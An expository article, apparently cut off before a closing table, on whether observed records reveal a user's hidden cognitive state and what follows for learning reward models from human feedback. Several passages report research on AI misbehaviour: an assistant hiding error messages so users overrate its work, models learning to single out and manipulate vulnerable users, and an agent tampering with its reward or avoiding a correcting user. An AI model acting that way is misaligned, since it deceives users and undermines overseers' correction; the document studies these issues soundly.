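# Whether a System's Observed State Reveals a User's Hidden Cognitive State, and What Follows for Learning from Feedback

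## Rewards, feedback and the state of the user's mind

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the term broadly, to include both the deliberate judgement of someone paid to compare two answers and implicit feedback, such as a viewer's click on a video. Developers rely on such judgements because nobody knows how to write a formula that defines a helpful reply or a well-chosen film.

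A judgement depends on the outcome, the person judging it, and that person's condition at the time. The same viewer may finish a documentary on Sunday but abandon it on Monday after a long shift. The video service records that the viewer stopped watching, but not the shift. It therefore matters in practice how much of a person's state of mind a system could work out from its records. Much of the theory of learning from feedback assumes that the records are enough.

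### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system finds itself in a state s and takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the system receives a number, the reward R(s, a, s′). The word "Markov" refers to that "only": given the current state, earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of the next one. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up the rewards over H steps, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

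$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The definition leaves open what goes into a state. For a recommender, the state might include the user's viewing history, the time of day and the catalogue. For a chat assistant, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. It adds that many methods handle each prompt as a separate one-step problem, with no later state to plan for. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) uses smaller steps, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

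The *observed state* is everything the system has as input when it acts or predicts feedback, including the current request, the interaction history and any stored memories. The system treats two evenings with the same observed state the same way, apart from random variation, however much they differ in other ways.

### From judgements to a reward model

In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Where no such score exists, developers have to estimate the reward by fitting a function to human feedback. This function, called the *reward model*, scores the system's behaviour and serves as the training objective.

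Ratings are the simpler form of feedback. A user marks a reply with a heart or a thumb, or leaves it unmarked, and the developers train a classifier to predict the probability of that mark from the conversation and the reply.

Comparisons take a little more work. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues borrow an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many language models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that second answer. To get from such choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how choice depends on value. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

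$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the value of a response, which nobody observes directly. If both responses have the same value, the person is equally likely to pick either. If the value of y₁ is higher by 1, the person picks it about 73% of the time; if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Fitting means adjusting the parameters of r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For a chat assistant, r is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

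The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as Liu and colleagues point out. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. The differences between scores are identifiable in this sense, but their absolute level is not. Since people compare responses to the same prompt, the added amount could even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predictions.

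The formula also omits the chooser's mood. It uses a single function r of the prompt and the response, so if the same person chooses differently on two occasions, the model treats the difference as noise.

Clicks fit the same scheme, though less directly. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose reading many kinds of human behaviour as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, even if nobody presented those options explicitly. The probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β·r(c)), where a large β describes a person who nearly always takes the best option. A comparison is the easy case because both options are shown. When someone switches a robot off, the implicit alternative is letting it carry on. On this reading, a person who clicks on a video chooses it over the other thumbnails on the screen and over closing the app.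 Jeon, Milli and Dragan note that a designer who guesses the implicit options wrongly may infer the wrong reward.

### Training a policy on the model

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to produce behaviour that scores well. For language models the usual objective, in the form Liu and colleagues give, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

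The first term is the expected score. The second is a penalty, of strength τ, on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of a reference model. The penalty is needed because a reward model is an imperfect estimate, and optimising hard against it tends to exploit its errors. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chat model at Meta partly on users' heart reactions, and found that giving the hearts too much weight produced replies that ended with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

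Some methods, most famously Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. They still make the Bradley-Terry assumption, with a single reward function r.

### The cognitive state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace that single reward function with a family of them. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) consists of

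- a set S of states and a set A of actions, as before;
- a set Θ of cognitive states θ;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together;
- a reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ for each θ in Θ.

The *cognitive state* θ is everything internal to a person that affects how they evaluate an outcome at a given moment, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and fatigue. The same transition can therefore receive different rewards in different cognitive states, $R_\theta(s,a,s') \neq R_{\theta'}(s,a,s')$. In the paper's main example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores this at −100, but he would score the same exposure at +100 if he were a conspiracy theorist.

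In the transition function, θ′ depends on a, so the system's action can change the person who will judge its next action. An ordinary MDP with a fixed reward leaves this out. The framework has stayed in use mostly because of this feature. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for instance, uses it to treat preference change as something that system design must account for, where earlier models had treated it as noise.

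Carroll and colleagues define $R_\theta$ informally, as the output of a state-of-the-art reward-learning method used to learn how the person would evaluate any transition now. Such a method picks up hunger, low spirits and false beliefs along with settled preferences, because nothing in the procedure separates them. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the term "cognitive states" instead of the narrower "preferences". Whether the resulting mixture counts as what the person wants is a further question.

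Carroll and colleagues consider including θ in the MDP's state, with one reward function that depends on the enlarged state. They argue that if θ changes during a transition, someone still has to decide whether to evaluate the transition using the earlier or the later θ. There is also a practical problem, because a theorist can include θ in the state on paper, but a deployed service cannot measure it.

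### Acting under uncertainty about a hidden state

Decision theory has a standard tool for this situation, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The system can't see the true state and receives only signals whose probabilities depend on that state. It can keep a *belief state*, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. After each signal, the system accounts for how the hidden state may have changed, then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the signal in that state, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A policy that acts on the belief state can do as well as one that acts on the entire history.

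Kausik and colleagues apply this idea to human feedback. In their model, the person has an internal state, such as amusement, frustration or confidence that a text is making progress. The person's satisfaction depends on both that state and what the system did, and the feedback is a noisy signal of that satisfaction. They prove that a policy's expected reward can be computed by replacing the hidden process with the distribution of the internal state given the observed history. This distribution plays much the same role as a belief state. Their model differs from a POMDP in that the observed part (the text so far) follows Markov transitions, while the internal state may depend on the whole past. They restrict the problem in this way because learning a POMDP from data is statistically intractable in general.

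Under the observability assumption, the observed state determines the user's cognitive state θ. This is the limiting case in which the correct belief about θ always assigns probability 1 to a single value.

### Who gives the feedback

The relevant θ belongs to whoever gives the feedback, who may not be the user. In *first-person feedback*, users judge their own interaction with the system, while in *third-person feedback*, an annotator judges behaviour or conversations they took no part in.

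A recommender is the clearest first-person case, because the user who likes or skips a video is the same person whose past likes and skips make up the observed state. Carroll and colleagues are referring to this case when they call the observability assumption relatively reasonable.

Chat assistants can also collect first-person feedback, though often with a shorter record behind it. Han and colleagues studied Meta AI users, who could press on a reply to add a heart and did so for about one message in a thousand. The reward model for these hearts took as input up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the reply, so it could not use anything about the user's situation that did not appear there.

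A paid annotator, by contrast, applies written guidelines to a conversation between an assistant and somebody else, or perhaps to a prompt with two candidate answers. The annotator's mood shapes the judgement, but the text contains almost no evidence of that mood, even if it reveals a lot about the user's.

The same product can draw on both kinds of feedback. In addition to the model for hearts, Han and colleagues used a helpfulness model, fitted with a Bradley-Terry loss to annotators' comparisons, and a safety model that also relied on expert annotation. They trained the chat model on all three, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and either 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. When asking whether the cognitive state is observable in a system like this, one must first specify whether it is the user's or an annotator's.

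### What the system misses and what the person misses

"Partial observability" also describes a different problem, in which the person does not see what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and hides the error messages, so the user sees no errors and rates the work too highly. The paper's model assumes that the system fully observes its environment and that the human judge has fixed values and no changing inner state.

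Here the problem is reversed. The viewer knows well enough what was on the screen, but the service lacks information about the viewer. The two problems can occur together, as when an exhausted user rates an answer built on web searches that the user never saw. But they need different remedies, because showing the user a full log of the searches would give the system no information about the user's exhaustion.

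### A tired viewer and two videos

A small example with invented numbers makes the rest easier to follow. Each evening a video service offers one user either a short clip or a documentary. The user is tired on 60% of evenings and rested on 40%, and values the two videos as follows:

| | Clip | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Tired (60% of evenings) | 1 | 0 |
| Rested (40% of evenings) | 0 | 3 |

The service's only evidence of tiredness is whether the user opened the app late, which happens on 80% of tired evenings and 30% of rested ones.

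In the terms above, θ is "tired" or "rested", the observed state s is "late" or "not late", and the action is the choice of video. The feedback is first-person because the user judges what the service has just offered them. Opening the app late is evidence of tiredness, but the user also opens it late on some rested evenings and early on some tired ones.

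## What the observability assumption says and what it is used for

The observability assumption rules out cases like that of the video service, which cannot tell whether its user is tired. Carroll and colleagues introduce the assumption to help determine what a system trained on human feedback really maximises. Developers usually train such a system to maximise a single reward function R(s, a, s′) that does not include θ, yet the feedback behind R comes from people whose θ keeps changing. One therefore has to work out whose evaluations, and from which moments, ended up in R. There may be no clear answer for an arbitrary collection of feedback, but there is one if the observability assumption holds along with two others, shared dynamics and coverage.

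### The assumption itself

Each state s, in the wording of Carroll and colleagues, must be expressive enough to determine uniquely the cognitive state of the person who gives the feedback. In symbols,

$$\theta = f(s)$$

for some function f. Many observed states may go with one cognitive state, since a user can be tired after all sorts of viewing histories. But one observed state cannot go with two cognitive states. If a person would score any transition differently in θ than in θ′, then θ and θ′ must never occur with the same s. The video service fails this test, because "late" occurs with both tiredness and restedness. If the user wore a watch whose readings separated tired evenings from rested ones without error, and the service received those readings, f would exist.

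It is enough that s differs whenever θ does, because training can then attach different scores and actions to the different cases. Nobody has to write f down, and the system needs no variable for θ. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) observed this kind of implicit sorting in language models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with the rest. However, vulnerability is only one aspect of θ, and simulated users may reveal it more readily than real ones.

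### Many users, one reward model

A reward model usually learns from many people, so Carroll and colleagues add the assumption of *shared dynamics*, which says that the transition function T is the same for everyone. By the definition of θ, two people with the same s and θ give everything the same score. Under shared dynamics, the same action also changes them in the same way, so the system loses nothing by treating them as one person. Without shared dynamics, a short clip might energize one tired viewer and exhaust another, even though the two gave identical feedback before it. A service that plans the rest of the evening would need to tell them apart.

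One could keep the assumption by counting this difference between the viewers as part of θ. Observability then becomes a stronger assumption, because s must also reveal how each person responds to clips, along with anything else added to θ to make everyone's dynamics alike.

*Coverage* requires the training data to include enough of the combinations of state and cognitive state that will occur at deployment, and the reward model to be accurate on them. If θ = f(s), only combinations of the form (s, f(s)) can occur, so only those need covering. Even if f exists, the data may not reveal its value everywhere. For example, someone who has watched only old home videos for a week might be in one definite state of grief, but if no training user had such a history, the reward model's score for that person is a guess.

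Carroll and colleagues grant that coverage may look unrealistic. They find it more plausible with a large and varied population, because when people share the same dynamics, one person's data can fill gaps in another's. They also sketch a procedure for learning the whole DR-MDP, which groups people by their current θ, learns one reward function per group, and estimates T from recorded trajectories. The procedure assumes that θ can be observed in the data.

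### What the trained system then optimises

Claim 2 of the paper is that, under the three assumptions, the learned function R̂(s, a, s′) equals R̂_θ(s, a, s′) for some θ, and how the developers collected the feedback determines which θ. A system that maximises the sum of R̂ therefore implicitly maximises a DR-MDP objective. With new users, it should behave much as it would if the developers had modelled θ explicitly. The proof is informal. It assumes that people report a numerical reward for each transition, and it covers three ways of collecting feedback, which are not presented as exhaustive.

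**Feedback from the current θ.** When people judge each step as it happens, the reward at time t comes from θ at time t. Observability allows a substitution:

$$R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = R_{f(s_t)}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The right-hand side depends only on the observed states and the action, so an ordinary reward model can represent it exactly without taking θ as an input. The system then maximises $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning on clicks do this, as would a chat assistant whose developers optimise whole conversations using a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply. Each evaluation in such data comes from the user's cognitive state at the time. The user watched Tuesday's clip while tired, so the data don't include what they would think of it when rested.

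**Feedback from a θ that depends on the trajectory.** A user may instead judge a whole conversation at its end. The user's final cognitive state then determines the score for every step, including steps taken when the user felt differently, and the system maximises $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the *final reward*. Or a developer might ask a user about their wishes once, at the start, and then train on the resulting reward model over long simulated interactions. In that case the system maximises the *initial reward*, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$.

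The substitution is less direct here because observability yields the user's θ at time t from the state at time t, but the score of that step depends on the user's θ at some other time. The reward model therefore also needs the final state or a record of the initial one. A construction elsewhere in the paper handles every such objective by putting the entire history into the state, setting the reward to zero until the last step, and then giving a reward equal to the value of the whole trajectory.

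**Feedback from one fixed θ.** All the judgements may come from a single cognitive state θ\*, which need not occur in the interaction. Methods that try to remove cognitive biases from feedback to recover a person's "true" preferences come close to this. The objective is the *privileged reward*, $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Since θ\* never varies, the reward model does not need s to reveal it. The policy still benefits if s reveals the user's own θ, because the user's reaction to an action depends on that θ, regardless of which cognitive state is used to judge the result.

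Two evenings with the video service show how much the choice matters. Suppose that the service can now detect tiredness without error, and that the user is rested on Monday and tired on Tuesday whatever they watch. With the same values as before, the four possible schedules score as follows:

| Monday, Tuesday | Real-time reward | Final reward (tired) | Initial reward (rested) |
|---|---|---|---|
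| Documentary, documentary | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Documentary, clip | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Clip, documentary | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Clip, clip | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each objective has a different best schedule, even though in every column the service has perfect information about the user's tiredness and cannot change it.

### Which cognitive state to judge by

If θ = f(s), each state determines θ, so observability has the same effect as including θ in the state. The table assumes this, and the three objectives still differ.

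Carroll and colleagues consider two readings of an MDP enlarged in this way, with a single reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′). On the first, the MDP prescribes real-time reward, so each step is scored by θ at the start of that step. Choosing θ over θ′ is arbitrary, and this reading also ignores evaluations the person makes in other cognitive states. For example, someone may object today to a future in which they are happily manipulated, and the objection seems to matter even though they would no longer raise it then. On the second reading, the enlarged MDP leaves the objective open. It then settles no more than a DR-MDP without a chosen objective, and its notation makes candidate objectives harder to compare.

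The construction with the whole history in the state proves that a single reward function always exists. However, someone has to choose the objective before they can write that function down, so the function cannot justify the choice.

Earlier work on agents that can alter their own reward functions separates the same two issues. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the parameters $\Theta_t$ of the reward function as variables that change alongside the state $S_t$. An agent at time k could maximise either of two sums:

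$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The left-hand sum scores each future state by the parameters in force at that time, while the right-hand sum scores them all by the agent's present parameters. In the paper's grid world, the parameters initially reward rocks. The agent can change them itself using switches, or visit a user who corrects them to reward diamonds. An agent that uses the parameters in force at each moment sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent that uses its present parameters, and takes into account how it will act later, avoids the user and the switches and collects rocks. These parameters are settings in a program, so they don't have to be inferred from a mind, but there is still the question of which parameters should count.

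If s and s′ reveal θ and θ′, a reward function can score the change from one cognitive state to the other. Bob could then give a low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist, separately from his score for seeing a conspiracy video. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that without observability, their framework can only indirectly represent people's views about being influenced.

### Users and annotators

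Carroll and colleagues judge θ = f(s) to be relatively reasonable for first-person feedback, such as a user's likes and comments, but they offer no measurements. They think the rich record of earlier interactions that comes with this feedback is probably enough to recover many aspects of the user's preferences, and of θ more broadly.

That is less than the assumption requires. A service could recover many aspects of θ and still miss a user's tiredness this evening, and θ = f(s) fails if even one missed aspect changes any score. The argument also works best for parts of θ that change slowly, such as taste in films, because years of records are relevant to them. It is much weaker for a mood that began an hour ago.

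They find the assumption more unrealistic for third-person feedback and suggest a weaker substitute. It assumes that every annotator begins each item in the same cognitive state θ₀, perhaps because all have read the same guidelines, and forms an opinion while reading. The annotator's final state then depends on the item and not on what happened earlier that day, so the item can replace s. If reading affects people partly at random, final states will vary, but reinforcement learning on the resulting reward model can still find the behaviour that scores best on average without observing θ.

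For a language model, each token counts as a step that may shift the annotator's opinion, and the annotator scores the response from their cognitive state after the last word. On this view, ordinary RLHF resembles final reward. An annotator who compares two responses must return to θ₀ before starting the second. Carroll and colleagues concede that this stretches the idea of preference change somewhat.

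The assumption that annotators start from the same cognitive state is also doubtful. Guidelines can plausibly get annotators to look for the same qualities in an answer. Less plausibly, they could undo fatigue at the end of a shift or the effect of having just read a much worse answer to the same question. Annotators with opposed political convictions also start from different cognitive states, and guidelines are unlikely to change that.

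If neither the assumption nor the substitute holds, the reward model mixes evaluations made by different people and in different cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues therefore think the objectives they assign to existing methods are probably favourable interpretations.

### Weaker versions

Many uses of the assumption need less than θ = f(s).

A system can ignore differences in θ that never affect reward. Suppose the viewer is sometimes tired from work and sometimes tired from sport, and values each of the two videos the same in both cases. To choose tonight's video, the service only has to separate tired from rested. To plan the whole week, it may also need to separate the two kinds of tiredness if tiredness from work lasts until Friday and tiredness from sport is gone by morning, because two cognitive states with the same scores today can lead to different scores tomorrow.

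Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state conditions under which a system can discard such detail. Their system acts on a summary $Z_t$ of its history $H_t$ of observations and actions. The summary is an *information state* if, for every action $A_t$,

- the expected reward given $Z_t$ and $A_t$ is the same as the expected reward given $H_t$ and $A_t$;
- the probabilities of the next summary given $Z_t$ and $A_t$ are the same as those given $H_t$ and $A_t$.

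The best policy based on an information state does as well as the best policy based on the full history. A system that looks only one step ahead needs only the condition on reward. So if s determines the part of θ that affects scores and whatever drives its future changes, the real-time case of Claim 2 still holds with a coarser θ.

However, the guarantee is only relative to the history. If the full history leaves a 50% chance that the user is tired, a summary that records this probability may meet both conditions. The service can then act as well as its information allows, but its reward model averages the user's tired and rested evaluations, so R̂ no longer equals the user's current reward function.

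The assumption can also be weakened by letting f be wrong occasionally. Suppose that under every policy, and at every step, the user's θ differs from f(s) with probability at most ε, and that the possible scores for a step span a range of width W. Replacing θ with f(s) then changes the expected real-time reward by at most εW per step, or HεW over H steps. A policy that is optimal for the substitute falls short of the true optimum by at most 2HεW, because the substitution can overestimate the chosen policy's reward by up to HεW and underestimate the best policy's by the same amount. Claim 2 therefore holds approximately if εW is small. Bob's two scores for the same conspiracy content differ by 200, so even an ε of 0.01 allows an average error of 2 points per step.

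*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) similarly bounds how much performance a controller loses by using an approximate summary. The result concerns worst cases and involves no probabilities, so it does not prove the bound above.

The probabilistic version requires the error rate to stay low under the policy that training produces, and that policy may bring users into situations where f is wrong more often than in the training data. A low average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one group of users. In the experiment by Williams and Carroll, where 2% of users were vulnerable, a system that treated everyone as robust would be wrong about only that 2%, but they are all the users for whom the distinction matters.

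The history may determine θ even when the current screen does not. A tired user's home page can look just like a rested user's, but the videos the tired user abandoned that evening distinguish the two. Claim 2 then holds unchanged, provided the developers give the history to both the reward model and the policy. Developers often keep only a fixed window of recent steps, but Sinha and Mahajan use this as an example of a summary that can fail to be an information state. The ten-turn limit on the reward model for Meta AI's hearts is one such window.

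For recommenders, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out how to use the history. They describe a user's preferences at time t by a hidden vector $u_t$. A neural network takes as input the history $h_t$, made up of the lists of items the user has seen and the user's choices from them, and outputs a probability distribution over the next preferences. Because nobody observes u, they train the network to predict the user's next choice x from a new list ℓ:

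$$P(x \mid \ell, h_t) = \sum_{u} P(x \mid u, \ell)\, P(u \mid h_t)$$

The first factor in the sum is an assumed model of how people with given preferences choose, and the second is the network's output. With simulated users, this method predicted changes in preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true dynamics. It still produces a probability distribution over u, so it would satisfy the observability assumption for preferences only if that distribution narrowed to a single value. Whether it does depends on how much each choice reveals about preferences and how much preferences change between choices.

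## When observations determine a hidden state

To infer a user's cognitive state from records, a service needs a model of how common each hidden state is, how people move between states and what they tend to do in each. It must then use the model to infer which state a particular person is in now, which is called *decoding*. Even if unlimited data identifies the model completely, the person's present state may remain uncertain.

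Take the video service again, and suppose that years of data have given it the exact figures: tiredness on 60% of evenings, and late openings on 80% of tired evenings and 30% of rested ones. Tonight the user opens the app late. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{tired} \mid \text{late}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.48}{0.60} = 0.8$$

After an early opening, the same calculation gives 0.12/0.40 = 0.3. More data would not change either number, because the figures are already exact. If the service guesses "tired" after every late opening and "rested" after every early one, it is wrong on 24% of evenings.

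### One observation, one hidden state

Decoding is easiest when every observation can come from only one hidden state. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, call such an environment a *block MDP*. A hidden state z produces an observation x with probability q(x | z), and no two hidden states can produce the same x. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each hidden state, and some function f recovers the state:

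$$z = f(x)$$

A watch's readings determine whether an evening is tired or rested if no reading occurs on both kinds of evening, even if the watch can show thousands of different readings. *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (2022) writes this condition as s = f(x), where s is the hidden state and x is the observation. This is the observability assumption θ = f(s) in different notation, with θ for the hidden state and s for the observed one.

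A decoder makes learning much easier. Viewing histories are nearly all different, so a system that treated each one as a separate state would rarely encounter the same state twice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the histories come from only eight hidden states, a system with a good decoder can plan as if it were in an ordinary MDP with eight states.

Everyday signals from users rarely fall into such blocks. Lu and Yang (2016) point out in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Recommender Systems* that a user who does not click on a recommendation may have disliked it or missed it. Sometimes only one of two responses is ambiguous. In *Optimal Recommendation to Users that React* (Meshram, Gopalan and Manjunath, 2016), a user's interest in an item such as a song is either high or low. A user with high interest always responds positively, and one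 with low interest does so with probability ρ. A negative response therefore reveals low interest, but a positive one can come from either state. If both states are equally likely beforehand and ρ is 0.25, a positive response raises the probability of high interest only to 0.8.

Even where a perfect decoder exists, the system still has to learn it without labels for the hidden states. Du and colleagues address this by training a function to predict the preceding hidden state and action from the current observation, using previously decoded states as the labels. Observations from the same hidden state lead to the same prediction, so the method can group them.

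This works only if different hidden states tend to have different predecessors. Let b(z) be the vector of probabilities for each preceding state-action pair, given the current hidden state z and assuming all preceding pairs were equally common. Du and colleagues require $\|b(z) - b(z')\|_1 \ge \gamma > 0$ for every two hidden states that can occur at the same step, and call this *separability*. Suppose that tiredness carries over to the next evening with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh at the usual odds of 60 to 40. The distance between the vectors for "tired" and "rested" is then about 1.6, out of a possible 2. If tiredness starts afresh every evening, the distance is zero, and this method could not learn to infer tiredness from the watch readings even though they would still determine it.

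Du and colleagues leave rewards out of their main problem, but user feedback can help here because a service can sort the watch readings by the ratings that go with them.

Du and colleagues admit that the block assumption "appears severe". They defend it with an earlier result that efficient learning requires it if the reward can depend arbitrarily on the hidden state. Most of θ probably affects ratings in more orderly ways, so the weaker conditions below may be enough.

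### A short history

A single image from a robot's camera may show where the robot is, but not how fast it is moving. Two or three images in a row show both. Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, use this example to introduce *m-step decodable* POMDPs, in which the last m observations, and the actions between them, determine the hidden state:

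$$z_h = \phi_h(x_{h-m+1}, a_{h-m+1}, \ldots, x_{h-1}, a_{h-1}, x_h)$$

With m = 1, this is the block condition. The equation has to hold only for histories that can actually occur.

A system may be able to decode some of a user's beliefs in this way. A viewer who knows how a thriller ends will probably rate it differently from one who doesn't. Tonight's home page looks the same for both, but last month's viewing record shows which of them has seen the film and so knows the ending, as long as the film is available nowhere else and nobody gives the ending away.

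In the model of Meshram and colleagues, recommending a song always leaves the user with low interest in it, so just after a recommendation the service knows the user's state from its own action. At each later step without a recommendation, low interest turns into high interest with probability q, so the probability of low interest after k steps is $(1-q)^k$. With q = 0.2, this falls to about one half after three steps.

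A longer history makes θ = f(s) more plausible, but it can also greatly increase the data needed to learn how to act on that history. The simplest way to use the last m steps is to treat each possible window of observations and actions as a separate state. With O possible observations and A actions, there are up to $O^m A^{m-1}$ of these states. A service with two kinds of observation, two actions and a memory of ten steps would have up to 524,288. Efroni and colleagues give an algorithm that needs no more data when the number of possible observations grows, but they also prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs an amount of data that grows as $A^m$.

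The observability assumption, θ = f(s), applies one of these two conditions to a person. It is the block condition if s contains only the service's current observations, and m-step decodability if s also contains recent history, where m is the length of the service's memory.

However, the theorems about learning do not automatically carry over to DR-MDPs. In a block MDP, the current hidden state generates each observation afresh. A user's viewing history, by contrast, still contains last month's choices, whatever the user's mood is now. In a DR-MDP, the next cognitive state may also depend on the observed state, as well as on θ and the action. A decoder may exist for users too, but the guarantees on how quickly a system can find it were proved for the simpler block MDP setting.

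### Informative observations without certainty

A system can often learn to act well even if it can never decode the hidden state. What it needs is for different beliefs about that state to predict different observations. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, define a condition called *γ-observability*. Let b and b′ be two belief states, and let $\mathbb{O}^\top b$ be the probabilities of the various observations if b is correct. The condition is that, for some γ > 0 and all b and b′,

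$$\|\mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b'\|_1 \ge \gamma\, \|b - b'\|_1$$

Their example is a noisy sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, so γ = 1/2. The video service also satisfies γ-observability with γ = 1/2. If two beliefs put the probability of tiredness at p and p′, the chances of a late opening under them differ by 0.5·|p − p′|, because 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Even so, a late opening leaves a 20% chance that the user is rested.

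"Observable" has a different meaning here than in "observability assumption". The inequality compares how often observations occur under two beliefs, and it does not guarantee certainty about one person on one evening.

It does guarantee that initial mistakes wear off. Suppose one observer starts with the correct probabilities and another treats all S hidden states as equally likely, and both apply Bayes' rule to the same observations. Golowich and colleagues prove that after t steps the expected distance between their beliefs is at most

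$$(1-\gamma^4)^t\, S$$

For two states and γ = 1/2, this bound drops below 0.1 after 47 steps, though actual beliefs may converge much sooner. So a service's first guess about a new user eventually stops mattering. A system can also act nearly optimally using only a fairly short window of recent observations and actions. But the observers may agree and still be uncertain, for example if they all assign a probability of 0.8 to the same state.

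Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, use a closely related condition. They arrange the observation probabilities in a matrix with one column for each hidden state. For the video service, with rows for "late" and "early" and columns for "tired" and "rested", the matrix is

$$\mathbb{O} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

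The POMDP is *weakly revealing* if this matrix has full column rank with some margin, meaning its S-th largest singular value is at least some α > 0. For the video service, this singular value is about 0.50. Liu, Chung and colleagues prove that their condition and γ-observability are equivalent up to factors that depend on the numbers of states and observations.

Different mixtures of hidden states can produce the same observations even when every two states differ in theirs. Suppose the user can also be bored, and opens the app late on 55% of bored evenings. All three rates differ, but a run of bored evenings produces the same share of late openings as an equal mix of tired and rested ones. The matrix now has three columns and only two rows, so its rank cannot be 3. The service would need either another signal or sequences of observations. Liu, Chung and colleagues therefore also define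 an m-step version, in which the next m observations have to distinguish the mixtures.

Their m-step condition uses later observations to determine the hidden state, while that of Efroni and colleagues uses earlier ones. This difference matters for learning from feedback because a service choosing tonight's video can use only what the user has done so far, while a developer fitting a reward model next month can also use what the user did in the days after each rating. The cognitive state behind an old rating may therefore be easier to infer than the current state of a user waiting for a recommendation.

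If observations reveal nothing about the hidden state until the last step, learning can require a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Liu, Chung and colleagues describe an environment that works like a combination lock. The hidden state begins as "good" and stays good only if the system takes the one correct action at each step, but the observations look the same either way until the last step. A subscriber would be similar if their goodwill depended on an exact sequence of recommendations and they showed no sign of it until the renewal date. In weakly revealing POMDPs, by contrast, the amount of data needed to find a near-optimal policy grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps and with 1/α (in the m-step version, it also grows exponentially with m). The computation may still take impractically long.

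### What more evenings add

How much the video service can learn from earlier evenings depends on how long tiredness lasts. Let p be the probability that the user was tired yesterday, given everything observed up to then, and let λ be the probability that yesterday's state carries over. Otherwise, the state starts afresh with a 60% chance of tiredness. Before the user opens the app today, the probability of tiredness is

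$$q = \lambda p + (1-\lambda) \times 0.6$$

and after a late opening it is 0.8q / (0.8q + 0.3(1 − q)). A run of late openings then gives the following probabilities:

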